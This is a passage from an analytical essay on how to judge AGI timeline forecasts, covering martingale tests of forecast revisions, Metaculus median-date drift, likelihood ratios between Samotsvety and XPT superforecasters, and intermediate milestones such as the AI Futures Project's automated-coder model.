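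Augenblick and Rabin used data from Mellers and colleagues to apply the rule to forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and volunteers who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Forecasters typically overreacted on these short questions, whereas critics of AI timelines usually complain that forecasters react too slowly.

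*Is Metaculus slow to update* found that, across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise in the forecast one day made a fall slightly more likely the next, so Metaculus doesn't look slow to update from day to day. Only the questions with the most predictions seemed to have any momentum, and it was slight. But a drift over years can be far too small to see in daily changes.

### The Metaculus AGI question

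The rule applies to probabilities, but the AGI question's headline forecast is a median date. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021), which uses retail demand as an example, avoids this kind of problem by tracking the probability of passing a fixed threshold. For AGI, the threshold can be a date.

In October 2025 Metaculus's median date for AGI was October 2033, meaning a 50% chance of AGI by then. Around the middle of 2026 the median was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability after October 2036. A straight line between those two points gives about a 62% chance by October 2033. The median moved three years earlier, but the probability of AGI by October 2033 rose only 12 points. That adds about 0.015 to the total movement, compared with an expected total of 0.25 for a forecast starting at 50%.

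The larger shift since 2020 is harder to excuse. Suppose the crowd gave AGI by 2040 a 20% chance in 2020, when its median was about 50 years away. Its estimate was about 50% in October 2022 and roughly 80% by mid-2026. Ignoring smaller changes in between, the squares of those two increases add up to 0.18, close to the 0.16 expected by resolution. The move to later dates during 2025 would add very little.

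The direction of the change was more surprising than its size. A coherent forecaster at 20% has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 80%, because a higher chance would pull the average of their later probabilities above 20%. So if the crowd was coherent in 2020, something happened that it thought had at most a 25% chance. That is a reason for suspicion, but events like that happen often.

The path of a single forecast can rarely show that a forecaster is updating incoherently. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the squared changes in a forecast starting at 10% must add up to more than 1.64 before we can reject coherence at the usual 5% level. A forecast swinging between 10% and 50% would need eleven one-way moves to exceed that total. They believe the true cutoff is lower, but they also prove that no single path can show that a forecaster moved too little.

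Their movement test also isn't good at detecting a bad starting point, which is the error people suspect in AI timelines. In one of their simulations, forecasters responded correctly to news but started at 60% when the right figure was 50%. With 100 separate forecasts, the movement test detected the problem 6% of the time, about as often as it raises false alarms. Checking whether the revisions averaged zero detected it 52% of the time. AI timelines can't provide 100 separate tests, because nearly everyone who moved to earlier dates was reacting to the same progress in language models.

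The Metaculus crowd also isn't one person. Its median can move because newcomers expect AGI sooner, even if nobody changes their mind.

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* disputes the advice, sometimes given to forecasters who keep revising in one direction, to make the whole revision at once. The advice is sound if the forecaster can already predict the next revision, but past revisions alone don't establish that. Someone who moved from 2031 to a much earlier date in early 2025, because of the trend since 2020, would have seen the crowd's forecast move later for the rest of the year.

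### Why median dates drift

A coherent forecaster can often predict which way their median date will move. Suppose someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%, which puts their median 20 years away. They can be nearly 97% sure that next year their median date will be one year later, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the median wait will still be 20 years. But they should expect their probability of AGI by any fixed date to be the same next year, on average, as it is now.

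The mean date follows the martingale rule. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes Nordhaus's test for such forecasts, which checks that revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. The paper also extends the idea to whole probability distributions. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't call any amount of movement in a mean suspicious without knowing how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from 2030 to the year 5030 makes the mean date 30 years later. We therefore can't tell from a chart of headline dates whether a forecaster overreacts, and groups that want others to check their revisions should publish probabilities for fixed years.

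### What an early deadline can settle

Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, and the XPT's superforecasters gave it 1%. If both groups had forecast the same event, its arrival by 2030 would be 31 times as likely under Samotsvety's forecast as under the superforecasters'. Its absence would be only about 1.4 times (99/69) as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under Samotsvety's. A reader who began with equal trust in the two forecasts would therefore put 97% of that trust in Samotsvety's if AGI arrived by 2030, but only 59% in the superforecasters' if it didn't.

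Both groups thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely, so a "no" would be much weaker evidence about whose forecast was better than a "yes". Samotsvety gave a 69% chance that it wouldn't happen, and it would take about ten independent questions like this resolving "no" to outweigh one "yes". It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss Samotsvety's timeline on 1 January 2031 because AGI hasn't arrived.

Later dates would be more informative about a slow timeline:

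| When AGI arrives | Samotsvety, January 2023 | XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | Forecast favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 31% | 1% | Samotsvety, 31 to 1 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 32% | 19.5% | Samotsvety, 1.6 to 1 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 18% | 54.3% | Superforecasters, 3 to 1 |
| Later or never | 19% | 25.2% | Superforecasters, 1.3 to 1 |

The superforecasters can gain at most a factor of about three on any row, while Samotsvety could gain a factor of 31 within a few years. But that larger factor is sensitive to the superforecasters' very low forecast of 1%, and would halve if they had said 2%.

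The bigger problem is that the groups forecast different events. Samotsvety forecast a pass on a Turing test and the superforecasters forecast Bostrom's verdict, so both could be right. Comparing them would require the superforecasters' probability for the Turing test. If that had been 8%, a pass would favour Samotsvety by about 4 to 1 instead of 31 to 1.

A ratio also compares only the forecasts we put into it. If AGI arrives by 2030, anyone who gave that a 60% chance will have done nearly twice as well as Samotsvety by this measure.

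### Milestones on the way

A timeline that puts AGI in the 2040s also has implications for what AI will do sooner, and these can be checked first. In 2022, AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, it could certainly do so by 2024. In Grace's next survey, in 2023, the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Readers could therefore see that something was wrong with the 2022 answers without waiting for the long-range forecast to resolve.

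Milestones are only useful if forecasters attach numbers to them. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of AI progress, including larger training runs and software that lets models act as agents, would keep working through 2028. So far he has been right, and his forecast would look like a complete success if he had not also given figures for the end of 2026, which were too low.

The AI Futures Project has published one of the most explicit links between short-run measures and a long-run date. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out a simple model of when an "automated coder" will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The time remaining is

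5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which points to about May 2028. It also implies a speed-up of about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If the true figure in November 2027 is 4, his timeline is in trouble well before the automated coder is due.

Checking those figures will be difficult because people already disagree about the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff put it at a factor of 4 in an April survey. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by about two years, to spring 2030. Revenue is much easier to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

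Forecasters also have to judge how a milestone relates to the final date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Scoring only his forecasts of time horizons would not show whether he was right to make the change.

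The project also forecast when the automated coder would arrive using time horizons and revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the methods share a model of how AI research speeds up and the same people chose the inputs. The project disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own figures for the speed-up.

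Since August the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes them clearer as statements about technology, but harder to score. If governments slow AI down and the automated coder hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecasters can reasonably say their condition wasn't met. Critics will then have to judge how much of the delay the slowdown caused.

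A forecaster can also be right about every milestone and wrong about AGI. Suppose two people both give a 70% chance that AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2028. They disagree about what would follow:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2035 if the milestone happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | Overall chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| B | 15% | 5% | 12% |

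The last column is the average of the other two, weighted 70% and 30%. If the milestone happens, both forecasters get the same Brier score, 0.09, but A should then move to 60% and B to 15%, so the gap between them grows from 33 points to 45. Tadepalli's argument that automated AI research may not soon lead to AGI is a real example of B's position. The XPT follow-up study had the same difficulty when it looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would settle its dispute over AI risk.

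Forecasters can make such disagreements easier to test by publishing the middle two columns in advance. If the milestone happens and A then says 45% instead of 60%, A should be able to name the other news that lowered the forecast. If A can't, readers will have found an inconsistency years before anyone knows whether AGI arrives by 2035.
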